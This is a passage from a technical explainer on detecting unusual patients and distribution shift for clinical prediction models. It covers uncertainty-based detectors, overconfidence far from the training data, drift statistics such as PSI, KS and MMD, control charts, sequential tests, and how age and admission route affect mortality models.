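Ulmer and colleagues tested whether a model's uncertainty identifies unusual patients in intensive care. Their models predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data, using 21,139 stays from MIMIC-III, a version of the Boston database, and 38,072 from eICU, which covers many US hospitals. They summarized 14 variables, such as heart rate and blood glucose, with six statistics over each of seven time periods, giving 588 inputs. The classifiers were logistic regression, single neural networks, ensembles and Bayesian networks. Nearly all predicted death with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.85. An autoencoder and a simple density model served as comparisons.

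In the first test, the researchers picked one input at random, multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient, and repeated this with 100 different inputs. A useful uncertainty score should separate corrupted records from intact ones more easily as the factor grows. For most of the classifiers, the AUROC for this separation instead fell far below 0.5 because they were more confident about the corrupted records. Separation did improve for the autoencoder, the density model and two of the classifiers, but one of those classifiers predicted death too poorly (an AUROC of about 0.6) to be of much use to a hospital. Meijerink and colleagues had already found the same rise in confidence with ensembles.

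In the second test, the researchers left a group of patients out of the training data and brought it back for testing. The groups included newborns, women, men, emergency admissions, planned admissions and patients with particular diagnoses. The methods reliably detected only the newborns. The autoencoder and density model struggled with many of the other groups, but failed less badly than the classifiers, for example on planned admissions. A warning about the newborns would have been justified, because models trained without them predicted their deaths with AUROCs of only 0.34 to 0.52.

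The planned admissions are harder to interpret. In MIMIC-III, 64% of their inputs differed significantly from those of the other patients, but the predictions of Meijerink and colleagues' ensembles were less uncertain, as measured by entropy, for them than for ordinary test patients. One likely reason is that entropy partly measures how ill a patient is. When the predicted risk is below 50%, entropy falls as risk falls, and planned admissions tend to have lower risks. Failing to flag them as unusual also did little harm, since most of Ulmer and colleagues' classifiers, trained without any planned admissions, still predicted deaths among them with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88.

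With emergency admissions withheld from training, the figure was only about 0.71 to 0.75, and the uncertainty scores in that study were barely better than chance for identifying emergency patients. Some of the loss must come from the smaller training set, since emergencies made up 87% of the patients. Meijerink and colleagues got a better result, with higher uncertainty for emergency patients, but they had given deaths extra weight in training, which changes the predicted risks and therefore the entropy.

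The test itself also has a problem, because a patient from a withheld group isn't necessarily outside the support of the training data. In a plot of the eICU data, planned admissions were scattered among the other patients, even though 81% of their inputs differed on average. A detector that gives such a patient an ordinary score may be right about the inputs.

### Why confidence can rise far from the data

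Suppose someone types an age of 800 instead of 80. The logistic model used earlier, with log-odds of −6 + 0.05 × age, then gives log-odds of 34 and a predicted risk that differs from 100% by less than one part in 100 trillion. The entropy is practically zero, so by this measure the prediction is more certain than it would be for any real patient.

ReLU networks, which become linear outside their training data, do something similar. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) that as inputs move away from the data in almost any direction, one of the predicted probabilities eventually approaches 100%, unless the network's scores for death and survival change at exactly the same rate. Rescaling the probabilities afterwards doesn't prevent this.

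The models in an ensemble may not disagree about a patient far from the training data. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) shows that averaging over models has the same defect as using a single model, even when only one input becomes extreme. For example, several logistic models with slopes for age from 0.04 to 0.06 might predict risks between 10% and 43% at age 95, and that disagreement is a useful warning. At age 800 they would all predict almost exactly 100%, so their disagreement would no longer flag the extreme input.

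Meijerink and colleagues point out that extreme predictions for extreme inputs are not entirely unreasonable. If risk rises with body temperature, a model should predict a very high risk at 100 °C, even though no patient can have that temperature. The same tendency lets a model make a sensible prediction for a fever slightly higher than any in its training data. The theorem also depends on inputs growing without limit, so a range check removes its worst cases.

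Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function network avoids this problem. The network adds up bump-shaped functions centred on training points. Far from the data, these functions are all close to zero, so the network gives nearly equal probabilities to all outcomes.

### Far cases and near ones

*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) is a much larger comparison, of 24 detectors on 54,826 patients from eICU and 18,180 from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. Seven of the detectors were density models or similar, and the other 17 used a trained mortality model. The AUROCs below are for eICU. The "Other database" column shows how well detectors recognised MIMIC-IV patients, and the last two columns show the results when one input was multiplied by 10 or by 1,000.

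| Detector | Other database | Age 70 or under, trained on over-70s | ×10 | ×1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Mahalanobis distance inside a residual network | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Highest predicted probability, plain network | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Highest predicted probability, transformer | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The second detector measures how far a patient is from the training patients, using the values that the network computes internally before it produces a probability. These distances performed about as well as the density models, so the earlier advice to avoid detectors attached to a classifier was too broad. The transformer, a type of network that relates the inputs to one another, was also less overconfident than the plain network, but in a small two-dimensional example it was still confident in some regions far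 from the data.

Detectors in this benchmark seem to recognise most cases that are far from the training data. This has limited use, because a detector may be responding to how a hospital works. In Ulmer and colleagues' study, the two databases hardly overlapped when plotted together, yet most neural networks trained on one predicted deaths in the other with an AUROC of 0.87. A hospital that withheld every flagged prediction there would have lost accurate ones.

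Detecting patients who are close to the training data remains an unsolved problem, and age is the most striking example. None of the 24 detectors achieved an AUROC above 0.52 on eICU or 0.57 on MIMIC-IV, but a range check on age would separate the two groups perfectly. A single score over hundreds of inputs dilutes a change in any one of them. If there are 588 independent inputs, each with a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance from the average is about 588 for an ordinary patient, with a standard deviation of 34. One input four standard deviations from its average adds only about 15, which gives an AUROC of roughly 0.62. Real inputs are correlated, so the exact figure will differ, but a hospital should keep its simple range checks after it installs a detector.

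### Newer models and fairer tests

Since then, researchers have begun using tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which take a table of past cases along with the new one and predict without further training. *TabPFN-3* (2026) lists stroke diagnosis and tuberculosis outcomes among the clinical applications. In *CCD*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied how well such models recognize unfamiliar data, using 14 general tables that were not hospital records.

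Their theory uses a simplified model in which past cases count for less the further they are from the new one. For a risk of death it amounts to

risk = (α × average death rate + weighted deaths) / (α + total weight),

where α is a constant. Far from the data the weights fall to zero and the risk returns to the average, so confidence falls instead of rising. This helps less when the outcome is rare. At the English hospital, a completely unfamiliar patient would get the average 94% chance of survival, and the highest-probability score would count that as confident. Real models don't always follow the theory either. On three of the tables, including one about dementia, TabPFN was more confident about rows far from its data.

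In many datasets the same person or source supplies several rows, and a random split puts some of them in the training set and some in the test set. Wu and colleagues found that this inflated the AUROC of all eight detectors they checked, by 5 to 16 points on a 100-point scale. They also found that 13 of 14 detectors gave higher scores to ordinary rows when those rows came from new people or sources. A cut-off taken from the training patients will therefore tend to produce too many alarms on new patients.

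The proposed remedy is to leave out whole groups of rows, score them against the remaining data, and compare each new row's score with those scores. Combining several distances with the model's confidence in this way gave a mean AUROC of 0.82 for recognising categories absent from the training data, compared with 0.74 for nearest-neighbour distance and 0.57 for the highest predicted probability. A hospital could do the same by leaving out all the rows from a patient together, or all the rows from a hospital if it plans to use the model elsewhere.

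### Unusual patients and shifting streams

Even a perfect patient-level detector would miss many shifts. If the share of patients over 85 doubles and the model was trained on thousands of such patients, the detector should flag none of the new arrivals, because none of them is unusual. Since the shift is visible only in the group, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) test a whole batch of new cases at once in *When to Trust a PFN*. They warn that tests on the inputs alone raise alarms over harmless shifts.

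Checking each patient can also reveal what a monitor of the average misses. Suppose four of the English hospital's roughly 1,900 usable admissions in a month have heart rates five standard deviations above average. They raise the monthly mean by about 0.01 standard deviations, which is less than its chance variation of about 0.02, so the monitor would not detect them. A check on each patient would flag all four. If one in a thousand ordinary patients exceeds the cut-off, it would also flag about two of them a month, and staff would have to look at all six to tell them apart. When two flags a month are normal, six or more occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so the count of flagged patients can reveal an influx that does not show in the average.

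## Measuring a shift in a stream of patients

To detect a change in its patients as a group, a hospital compares recent patients with earlier ones. It has to choose a reference window (the patients it treats as normal), a monitoring window (the recent ones), a statistic that measures the difference, a threshold for raising an alarm, and a rate of false alarms that its staff can live with. Guan and colleagues write the rule as

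δ(P_ref, P_cur) > ε,

where P_ref and P_cur are the distributions of the inputs in the two windows, δ is the statistic and ε is the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches smaller changes and causes more false alarms.

### Choosing the windows

A hospital can compare new patients with the training data to check whether the model was trained on similar patients, or with patients from the first months after launch to check whether anything has changed since then. A model bought from another hospital may extrapolate from its first day of use, which the second comparison would never reveal. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) simulates a similar problem with a test that compares each new case only with earlier cases from the same stream. Such a test cannot detect a shift that is there from the start, because it has no earlier, unshifted cases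 for comparison. When the shift came slightly later, the test still missed it in many runs.

A short monitoring window responds quickly to a change but contains few patients, while a long one mixes patients from before and after the change. Subasri and colleagues used a 14-day window, partly because the average stay in their hospitals was just under two weeks.

### One variable at a time

The population stability index (PSI) comes from banking. It divides a variable into bins and compares the share of patients in each. If q_j is the share of reference patients in bin j and P_j the share of recent ones,

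PSI = Σ (P_j − q_j) · ln(P_j / q_j).

The PSI is zero if the shares are identical and increases as they differ more. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give the usual interpretation, in which a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and more than 0.25 a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper cut-off at 0.2. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that people use these benchmarks without reference to error rates.

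The error rates depend heavily on the number of patients. If the reference sample is large and there has been no real change, the PSI times the number of recent patients roughly follows a chi-square distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than bins. With ten bins and 100 admissions a month, the PSI exceeds 0.1 by chance in about one month in three. At the English hospital, which has 1,900 usable admissions a month, the PSI rarely exceeds 0.01 by chance. A PSI of 0.05 there would be overwhelming evidence of a change, but the usual rule would not flag it. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) criticizes fixed cut-offs for the same reason and proposes critical values that depend on the sample size and the number of bins.

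PSI scores can also be misread when their units don't match those of the cut-offs. Lu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index*, compared the ages of US cancer patients in 2000 and 2016 and got a PSI of 2.96, which they read as a significant difference. But their worked table uses percentages, while the cut-offs are for proportions. Calculated with proportions, the PSI is 0.03, well below the 0.1 cut-off. This fits the study's other measure of effect size, which was small for every comparison. Since 2.96 was the largest score, if the other scores also use percentages, none would reach 0.1 when calculated with proportions.

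The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. Write F(x) for the share of patients with a value of x or less. The statistic is the largest gap between the two samples at any value:

D = max over x of |F_ref(x) − F_cur(x)|.

If 40% of reference patients were 60 or younger and only 30% of recent ones are, the gap at age 60 is 0.10. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, D has to exceed about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the two sample sizes. That limit is about 0.032 when one month is compared with a full year at the English hospital.

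The KS test assumes the values have an order, so it doesn't suit a variable such as route of admission, for which the PSI works. It is also less sensitive to shifts at the extremes, where both curves are close to 0 or 1. When changes in rare events matter, Dolin and colleagues recommend the Anderson-Darling test, which gives the extremes more weight.

### Several variables at once

Testing each variable separately can miss a change in how the variables are related. Suppose half the reference patients have a low heart rate and a low temperature, and the other half have a high heart rate and a high temperature. Among recent patients, half have a low heart rate and a high temperature, and the other half have a high heart rate and a low temperature. The distribution of each variable is unchanged, yet every recent patient has a combination that no reference patient had.

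Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this. It uses a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two patients as 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. Then

MMD² = average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the recent sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples.

In the example, suppose two patients who differ on one variable have similarity s, and two who differ on both have similarity s². The average similarity is (1 + s²)/2 within each sample and s between the samples, so MMD² = (1 − s)². If s = 0.4, MMD² is 0.36, compared with zero for two identical distributions.

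Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, use the kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), with σ set to the median distance between cases. They use a permutation test to estimate how large an MMD could arise by chance. The test pools the two samples, shuffles which cases count as recent, recomputes the MMD, and repeats this many times. If 10 of 1,000 shuffles give a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is about 0.01. The amount of computation grows with the square of the sample size (10,000 patients form about 50 million pairs), and Rabanser and colleagues used at most 1,000 recent cases.

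A domain classifier is a model trained to tell reference patients from recent ones. Rabanser and colleagues split both samples in half, train the classifier on the first halves, and test it on the second. If the samples are the same size and nothing has changed, it should be right about half the time. An accuracy of at least 55% on 1,000 held-out patients would occur by chance about once in a thousand tests. Ranking the recent patients by how confidently the classifier identified them as recent also helps staff find out what has changed.

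Clinical researchers had already used this idea to compare groups of patients. In *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) proposed a "membership model", a logistic regression that predicts whether a patient belongs to the sample used to develop a prediction model or the one used to validate it. They wanted to know whether a validation study had tested the prediction model on new kinds of patients or only on patients similar to those in the development sample. The membership model's inputs include the outcome as well as the predictors, so a hospital that wants to monitor patients before their outcomes are known has to leave out the outcome.

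Their example was a model for blood clots in the leg, developed on 1,295 primary-care patients. The membership model's AUROC was 0.56 for the first validation sample, which was therefore much like the original. It was 0.71 and 0.68 for the other two, but the clot model performed adequately in all three. The second sample may have been easy to recognise partly because almost nobody in it took oral contraceptives, compared with 10% of the original patients. The absence of a group makes a sample easier to recognise without requiring the prediction model to extrapolate.

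### Testing the model's outputs

Black-box shift estimation tests the model's predictions instead of its inputs. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. By January, it classifies 5% of patients as having pneumonia. The method estimates the true new rate assuming label shift, where the disease becomes more common but looks the same in those who have it.

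Suppose a model flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without. If it now flags 17% of all patients, the rate r must satisfy

0.8r + 0.1(1 − r) = 0.17,

so r is 10%. With more than two outcomes this becomes a set of linear equations, w = C⁻¹μ. Here C holds the share of past patients with each combination of prediction and true outcome, μ the share of recent patients with each prediction, and w the factor by which each outcome has become more or less common. If the model flagged sick and healthy patients equally often, the equations would have no unique solution.

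A hospital can detect a shift without estimating its size by running a KS test on the predicted probabilities. Rabanser and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits and small photographs, using many kinds of simulated shift. With 1,000 recent images, the KS test detected 70% of the shifts and the domain classifier detected 51%. With 100 images, they detected 47% and 21%.

The method gives wrong answers if label shift doesn't hold. For example, a new scanner that makes healthy lungs look cloudy would appear as an epidemic. The method can also miss extrapolation completely. The decision tree described earlier predicts a 12% risk at ages 80, 95 and 110, so replacing 80-year-old patients with 95-year-olds would leave its outputs unchanged.

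### A tenfold rise in patients over 90

Suppose patients over 90 rise from 0.1% to 1% of admissions, and the hospital puts everyone else in one bin. Then

PSI = (0.010 − 0.001) · ln(0.010/0.001) + (0.990 − 0.999) · ln(0.990/0.999) = 0.0207 + 0.0001 ≈ 0.02.

A PSI of 0.02 is a fifth of the customary threshold of 0.1. Patients over 90 would have to make up about 3% of admissions, thirty times their original share, for the PSI to reach that threshold. If age were divided into ten equal-sized groups, these patients would share a bin with many people in their eighties, and the shift that gave a PSI of 0.02 would give only about 0.001.

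The table compares this with a larger but less worrying change, in which the share of patients aged 60 or over rises from 50% to 66%. Each case assumes a model trained on 10,000 patients and uses two age groups.

| Measure | Over-90s rise from 0.1% to 1% | Over-60s rise from 50% to 66% |
|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| KS statistic | 0.009 | 0.16 |
| Best possible accuracy of a domain classifier | 50.5% | 58% |
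| Largest relative change in any group | 9 | 0.32 |
| Training patients in the growing group | 10 | 5,000 |

The first three measures all rank the second change as much larger because they depend on how many patients have moved, so they don't measure extrapolation. The reliability of a prediction depends on how many training patients were similar to the new patient, and the model has 500 times as many in the second case.

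The fourth measure, discussed by du Pisanie and colleagues, does pick out the over-90s, but they warn that it exaggerates small changes when a variable has many small groups. They also propose an averaged effect size with a cut-off of 0.1. With two age groups, this gives 0.28 for the over-90s, but it gives only 0.003 if the hospital divides everyone else into ten groups. Whether it raises an alarm therefore depends on how the hospital groups the younger patients.

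If the reference sample has no patients over 90, the PSI is infinite as soon as one arrives. When the reference is the training data, an infinite PSI means that a patient has arrived in a bin with no training examples. Merging bins to keep the PSI finite can hide the fact that the model is extrapolating for that patient.

### Counting patients outside the support

A more direct method is to count the patients who fall outside the support. Before monitoring starts, the hospital sets a rule for identifying them, such as anyone in an age group with fewer than 50 training patients, or anyone whose distance from the nearest training patients exceeds a cut-off. It then measures the share of ordinary patients who meet the rule, using patients who weren't in the training data, and tracks that share from month to month. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical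 Process Control* uses a related method for scans, and flags any image whose distance measure is more than three standard deviations from the average for the training images.

If the English hospital normally sees about two such patients a month, as in the earlier heart-rate example, an alarm set three standard deviations above the average goes off at seven. If their share rises from 0.1% to 1%, the hospital should expect 19 a month, and the alarm is practically certain to go off in the first month. The KS test on age would probably miss the same change, since it would produce a gap of only 0.009, far below the limit of 0.032. The count would stay the same if the share of patients over 60 rose from 50% to 66%, as long as the model had plenty of training patients of every age involved.

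Counting has its own weakness because the numbers are small. If the share only doubled, to 0.2%, the count would reach seven in about 9% of months.

### Common causes of misleading results

Small samples miss real shifts, especially when only a few patients are affected. Rabanser and colleagues found that, with 1,000 images, the best single-variable method detected a simulated shift 84% of the time when it altered every image and 54% of the time when it altered one in ten. They suggest that outlier detection may work better for shifts that affect few images.

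In very large samples, a test can detect changes too small to matter. du Pisanie and colleagues describe a variable, the share of men, that moves from 50% to 50.5% in a sample of 100,000 people. The KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, but few people would rebuild a model over half a percentage point. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the standard training and test sets of a well-known collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes slant slightly differently in the two sets. A hospital with a lot of data should therefore set a minimum size of change as well as a significance level.

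Every extra variable adds false alarms. Testing 91 independent inputs at the 5% level gives between four and five false alarms on average, and a 99% chance of at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.055%. For a simple comparison of averages, the hospital then needs more than twice as many patients to detect the same shift. Dolin and colleagues suggest methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. These methods allow some false alarms in return for missing fewer real changes.

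Seasonal changes can look like drift. Patients in a January with many influenza cases will differ from those in a July reference window, and this will happen every year. If the hospital has the records, it can compare January with previous Januaries. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, suggest predicting a variable's value from known causes such as the season, and monitoring the difference between the observed and predicted values.

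Adjustment can also hide a change that matters. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tracks how often AI programs report findings on chest X-rays, after adjusting for age and sex. This prevents false alarms when the patient population gets older, but the chart isn't designed to show that shift. A hospital that adjusts this way needs a separate chart for age.

A test can miss slow change if its reference window moves. Suppose the average age of admissions rises by 0.1 years a month and the hospital compares each month with the previous one. If ages have a standard deviation of 20 years, the difference between two months of 1,900 patients varies by about 0.65 years by chance, so the test almost never detects the trend. After five years, patients are six years older on average, which a fixed reference would show as a difference of about 13 standard errors. A reference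 that keeps growing is better than one that moves, but Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, point out that it gradually absorbs patients who arrive after a change, so later ones look normal.

### Control charts

Hospitals already use control charts to monitor the quality of care, and Feng and colleagues recommend them for prediction models. A control chart plots a statistic over time with limits for its normal range. *State of the AI* describes a radiology department that checks its own AI programs for technical failures daily and for data drift weekly, using control charts among other graphs.

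The simplest version, the Shewhart chart, judges each point separately. It is good at catching sudden, large changes. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k), with an alarm when S_t > h.

Here z_t is how many standard deviations the new value is above normal, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. With the common settings k = 0.5 and h = 5, a lasting rise of one standard deviation adds about 0.5 to the sum at each point and triggers an alarm after about 10 points. A Shewhart chart with its limit at three standard deviations has a 2.3% chance of detecting that rise at each point, so it takes 44 points on average. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart also builds up evidence, but gives older values less and less weight. Multivariate versions of these charts track several inputs together.

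A CUSUM chart of patients outside the support would help detect the doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% that monthly counts usually miss. Like other standard charts, though, it limits only the average rate of false alarms, so one will occur if the chart runs for long enough.

### Tests that allow repeated looks

Ordinary significance tests have the same problem, as *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) emphasises. A test at the 5% significance level, run every week on independent samples, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

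Sequential tests based on betting keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a fixed level, however often the hospital checks. To monitor the share of patients over 90, the hospital starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 10 for each patient over 90 and by 0.991 for each other patient. If the true share is still 0.1%, the bet is fair, because 0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × 0.991 = 1. A theorem Jean Ville published in 1939 implies that a stake that starts at 1 in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The hospital can therefore check after every patient and raise an alarm when the stake reaches 20. If the share has risen to 1%, this takes about 210 patients, or three to four days of admissions.

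But this simple bet is slow to detect a change that comes late, because the stake usually shrinks while there is no change and has to recover before it can reach 20. After a year without change, detecting the same rise would take nearly six months.

In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) solve this by dividing the stake among all possible starting times. Each portion is not bet until its starting time, so the portion that starts just after the change has lost nothing. With this division, the bet on the over-90s would take about three weeks to detect the shift after a quiet year, instead of six months. Their full method also uses the data to set the direction and size of the bet.

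In one simulation by Liu and colleagues, an older test's median delay in detecting a shift rose from 24 observations when the shift was immediate to 216 when it came after 4,000 normal observations. With the new method, delays in the simulations grew by only two to four observations each time the normal period before the shift became 2.7 times longer. When photographs became corrupted after 8,000 clean ones, the median delay was 245 observations with the older test and 51 with the new method. Liu and colleagues also prove that the delay must grow somewhat with the length of the normal period for any test with the same guarantee.

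The bet on the over-90s assumed that the hospital knew their normal share exactly, but in practice it has only a finite reference sample. The test of Liu and colleagues ranks each new patient's score against a fixed reference, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracts an allowance for sampling error. With 1,000 reference patients and 95% confidence, the simplest version of this allowance is 0.043, so the average rank has to move from 0.5 by more than that. The tenfold rise in patients over 90 would move the average rank for age by only 0.0045. A test on age ranks would be unlikely to detect it, however long it ran, so the hospital's choice of what to bet on matters.

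Kuang and Xia avoid this penalty by calculating the exact probability of each possible next rank, given the ranks so far. They offer one bet for values that move up or down and another for values that move towards both extremes. If a hospital starts admitting more patients with high fevers and a similar number of extra patients with hypothermia, the average rank for temperature may not change, but the second bet will detect the shift. They also prove that the size of the reference sample limits the power of any test that makes no assumptions about the distribution.

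The guarantees of both methods assume that, without a shift, patients are independent draws from one distribution. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) warns that dependence between a monitor's successive scores violates this kind of assumption, and that overlapping windows can make the dependence worse. If a model makes a new prediction every day, a patient who stays for ten days contributes ten records. A household with influenza can also supply several similar patients at once. Using one record per admission removes the repeated records but not the similarity within households. A winter rise in fevers is a real change in the inputs, so even a valid test can raise an alarm every winter unless the hospital first adjusts for the season.

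## Age, referral source and hospital type

Age is useful to monitor because most clinical prediction models use it and nearly every record contains it. It also changes the meaning of other inputs, and training data often contain little data on either the youngest or the oldest patients. Referral source matters because it is a proxy for facts about patients that the model never receives.

### The same heart rate at different ages

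A heart rate of 130 beats a minute is ordinary in a newborn but very unusual in a teenager at rest. Bae, Kim and Lee (2020), in *Distribution of Pediatric Vital Signs in the Emergency Department*, calculated centiles from 1,454,372 heart rates of children who came to Korean emergency departments with a normal temperature. The median was 139 in babies under three months and 85 in 15-year-olds, and the 99th centile for 15-year-olds was 120.

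A model of the form

log-odds = a + b × age + c × heart rate

can't represent this, because ten extra beats a minute add the same amount to the log-odds at every age. *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, a review, lists three remedies for children: fitting separate models to different age groups, rescaling each vital sign by what is normal for the child's age, or letting age alter the effect of the other inputs. Without one of these, a hospital that starts admitting more babies will feed the model heart rates that it misreads, even if every value is within the training range.

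Older patients present the opposite difficulty, because their vital signs can look normal when they are seriously ill. In *One Score Fits All?*, Maccauro, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 36 studies of early warning scores, which add up points for abnormal vital signs, in emergency patients aged 65 and over. Long-standing high blood pressure can hide a dangerous drop, because a systolic pressure of 115 looks healthy but can be too low for someone whose usual reading is 160. Older patients' heart rates also rise less under stress, and they are less likely to have a fever. In one of the studies, NEWS2, the current version of the British National Early Warning Score, predicted death within 30 days with an AUROC of 0.70 in frail patients over 75 and 0.88 in younger patients. This comparison can't separate the effects of age and frailty.

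NEWS doesn't include age, and in a Danish study that the review covers, it underestimated the risk of death in patients over 80. As the share of such patients grows, the average risk at a NEWS of 5 should rise, even if an 85-year-old with given readings runs the same risk as before. An ageing population therefore looks like concept shift when age isn't among a model's inputs.

Adding age to NEWS improved its predictions of death but not of admission to intensive care. Maccauro and colleagues suggest that doctors less often consider older patients with other illnesses for intensive care. If so, a hospital that changed its policy on admitting over-80s to intensive care would change how age relates to this outcome, even if its patients' ages stayed the same.

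### Many young patients, few bad outcomes

*Early warning score adjusted for age to predict the composite outcome* (Shamout, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) used vital signs from 142,806 adult admissions in Oxford to predict death, cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care. Patients aged 16 to 25 accounted for 10,119 admissions, but only 57 of these included one of the three events, compared with 1,116 of 27,762 for patients aged 80 or over. The younger group would pass almost any rule based on the number of training patients, despite having so few events.

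The 57 events give an overall rate in young adults of about 0.6%, with a standard error of roughly 13% of that rate, but they are far too few to show how the risk varies with heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and breathing rate together. When the outcome is rare, a rule for where the support ends should be based on the number of events as well as the number of patients.

To correct for age, Shamout and colleagues set the score's thresholds separately for each year of age, using data from patients within five years of that age. On later Oxford patients aged 16 to 45, their score had an AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.763 for NEWS. It had to flag 28.6% of all observations to catch 80% of those made within 24 hours of an event, while NEWS had to flag 52.4%.

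The gain almost disappeared in Portsmouth, where the AUROCs were 0.840 and 0.836. The Portsmouth result deserves more weight because the data there included 290 admissions of patients under 40 with an event, while the later Oxford data included only 47. The paper's confidence intervals are narrow partly because they were calculated as if each set of observations were independent, although one patient can supply dozens of sets. In patients aged 46 and over, NEWS was slightly better in Portsmouth and slightly worse in Oxford. So the physiological reasons for adjusting by age are strong, but the measured benefit in adults is uncertain.

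### What the route into hospital stands for

A patient who arrives from another hospital has already had treatment. Fluids and drugs may have brought the blood pressure back to normal, and earlier test results may be in a record system the model can't access. The first hospital may also have sent the patient on because the treatment wasn't working. If the model receives only the latest measurements, its inputs will resemble those of a fairly healthy patient.

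Escarce and Kelley (1990), in *Admission Source to the Medical Intensive Care Unit Predicts Hospital Death*, found this pattern with APACHE II, an intensive-care severity score. The score predicted that 25% of patients who came directly from the emergency department would die, and 22% did. It predicted 21% for transfers from other hospitals, but 36% died. For patients from the hospital's own wards, it predicted 38%, but 55% died. The study had only 235 patients, so each percentage is rough, but admission source still predicted death after the researchers adjusted for the score.

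Suppose a unit's patients all come from the emergency department or other hospitals, and the share from other hospitals rises from 10% to 40%. At Escarce and Kelley's rates, the average predicted risk would fall from 24.6% to 23.4%, while the actual death rate would rise from 23.4% to 27.6%. A hospital that monitored only the predictions would wrongly conclude that its patients had become slightly healthier.

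As with vaccination status, this change is concept shift if the model's inputs leave out the route, and covariate shift if they include it and the risks within each route stay the same. A hospital can monitor the route either way, since its admissions system records it.

Swedish data on children provide weaker evidence of the same effect. *Paediatric Index of Mortality 3 in Sweden* (Engerström, Daham and colleagues, 2026) reports that children who moved between intensive care units had an average predicted risk of death of 7.5% at the first unit and 6.6% at the second. Treatment at the first unit may have improved their measurements without lowering their actual risk, or it may have lowered that risk too. The paper doesn't compare the 6.6% with the number of transferred children who died.

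The reason for a transfer matters as much as the transfer itself. *The mortality of critically ill patients was not associated with inter-hospital transfer* covers 573 patients who were transferred because their hospitals had run out of intensive care beds. Within 90 days, 33% of them died, compared with 27% of patients who stayed. After adjustment for age, severity, diagnosis and other factors, there was no clear difference in mortality (odds ratio for death 0.92, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.14). *Inter-hospital ICU-to-ICU transfer of critically ill COVID-19 patients*, a review of nine studies, also found no clear increase in mortality after adjustment.

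Other evidence conflicts with this. In *Impact of Intensive Care Unit Type and Organizational Factors on Mortality*, patients who went from medical wards to an intensive care unit elsewhere had more than three times the odds of death, even after adjustment. The paper's explanation is gaps in care between teams, although unmeasured differences in severity remain possible.

A model that uses "transfer" as an input learns how transfer was related to outcome in its training data. If most of those transfers were patients whom a smaller hospital couldn't treat, and the region later starts moving patients to free up beds, the same code will describe a different group. The model will probably overestimate their risk, and counting transfers alone won't show that the reasons for them have changed.

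### Planned and emergency admissions

In the Swedish data, 32 of the 6,276 children with planned admissions (0.5%) died in intensive care, compared with 3.3% of those with unplanned admissions. If planned admissions fell from a third of the total to a tenth, as might happen when a hospital cancels surgery, the overall death rate would rise from 2.4% to 3.0% even if the risk in each group stayed the same.

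The route also affects how to read other inputs. Mechanical ventilation in the first hour often means that a child can't breathe unaided, but after a major operation it may only mean that the anaesthetic hasn't worn off. Of all the children on a ventilator in that first hour, 4.7% died, compared with 0.8% of children who came from heart surgery that used a heart-lung machine, many of whom would have been on ventilators.

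The risk of a planned or unplanned admission can differ between types of unit. Planned cases made up 43% of admissions to Sweden's specialist children's units and 16% of children's admissions to general units. If each type of admission had the same risk in both places, about 2.1% of children would have died in the specialist units and 2.8% in the general ones. The actual death rates were 2.5% and 1.5%. The general units had twice the share of children with low-risk diagnoses, so an unplanned admission there was often much less serious.

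Researchers often exclude planned admissions. Shamout and colleagues did so when they tested their score, following earlier work on such scores. Their test therefore gives no evidence of the score's accuracy in patients recovering from planned surgery. Ulmer and colleagues' results suggest that moving a score from emergency patients to planned ones may do little harm, but that moving it the other way is riskier.

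### Referral bias

Diagnostic researchers call a closely related problem referral bias. It arises when someone has already selected the patients who enter a study, so a test's accuracy in the study doesn't apply to unselected patients or to patients selected differently.

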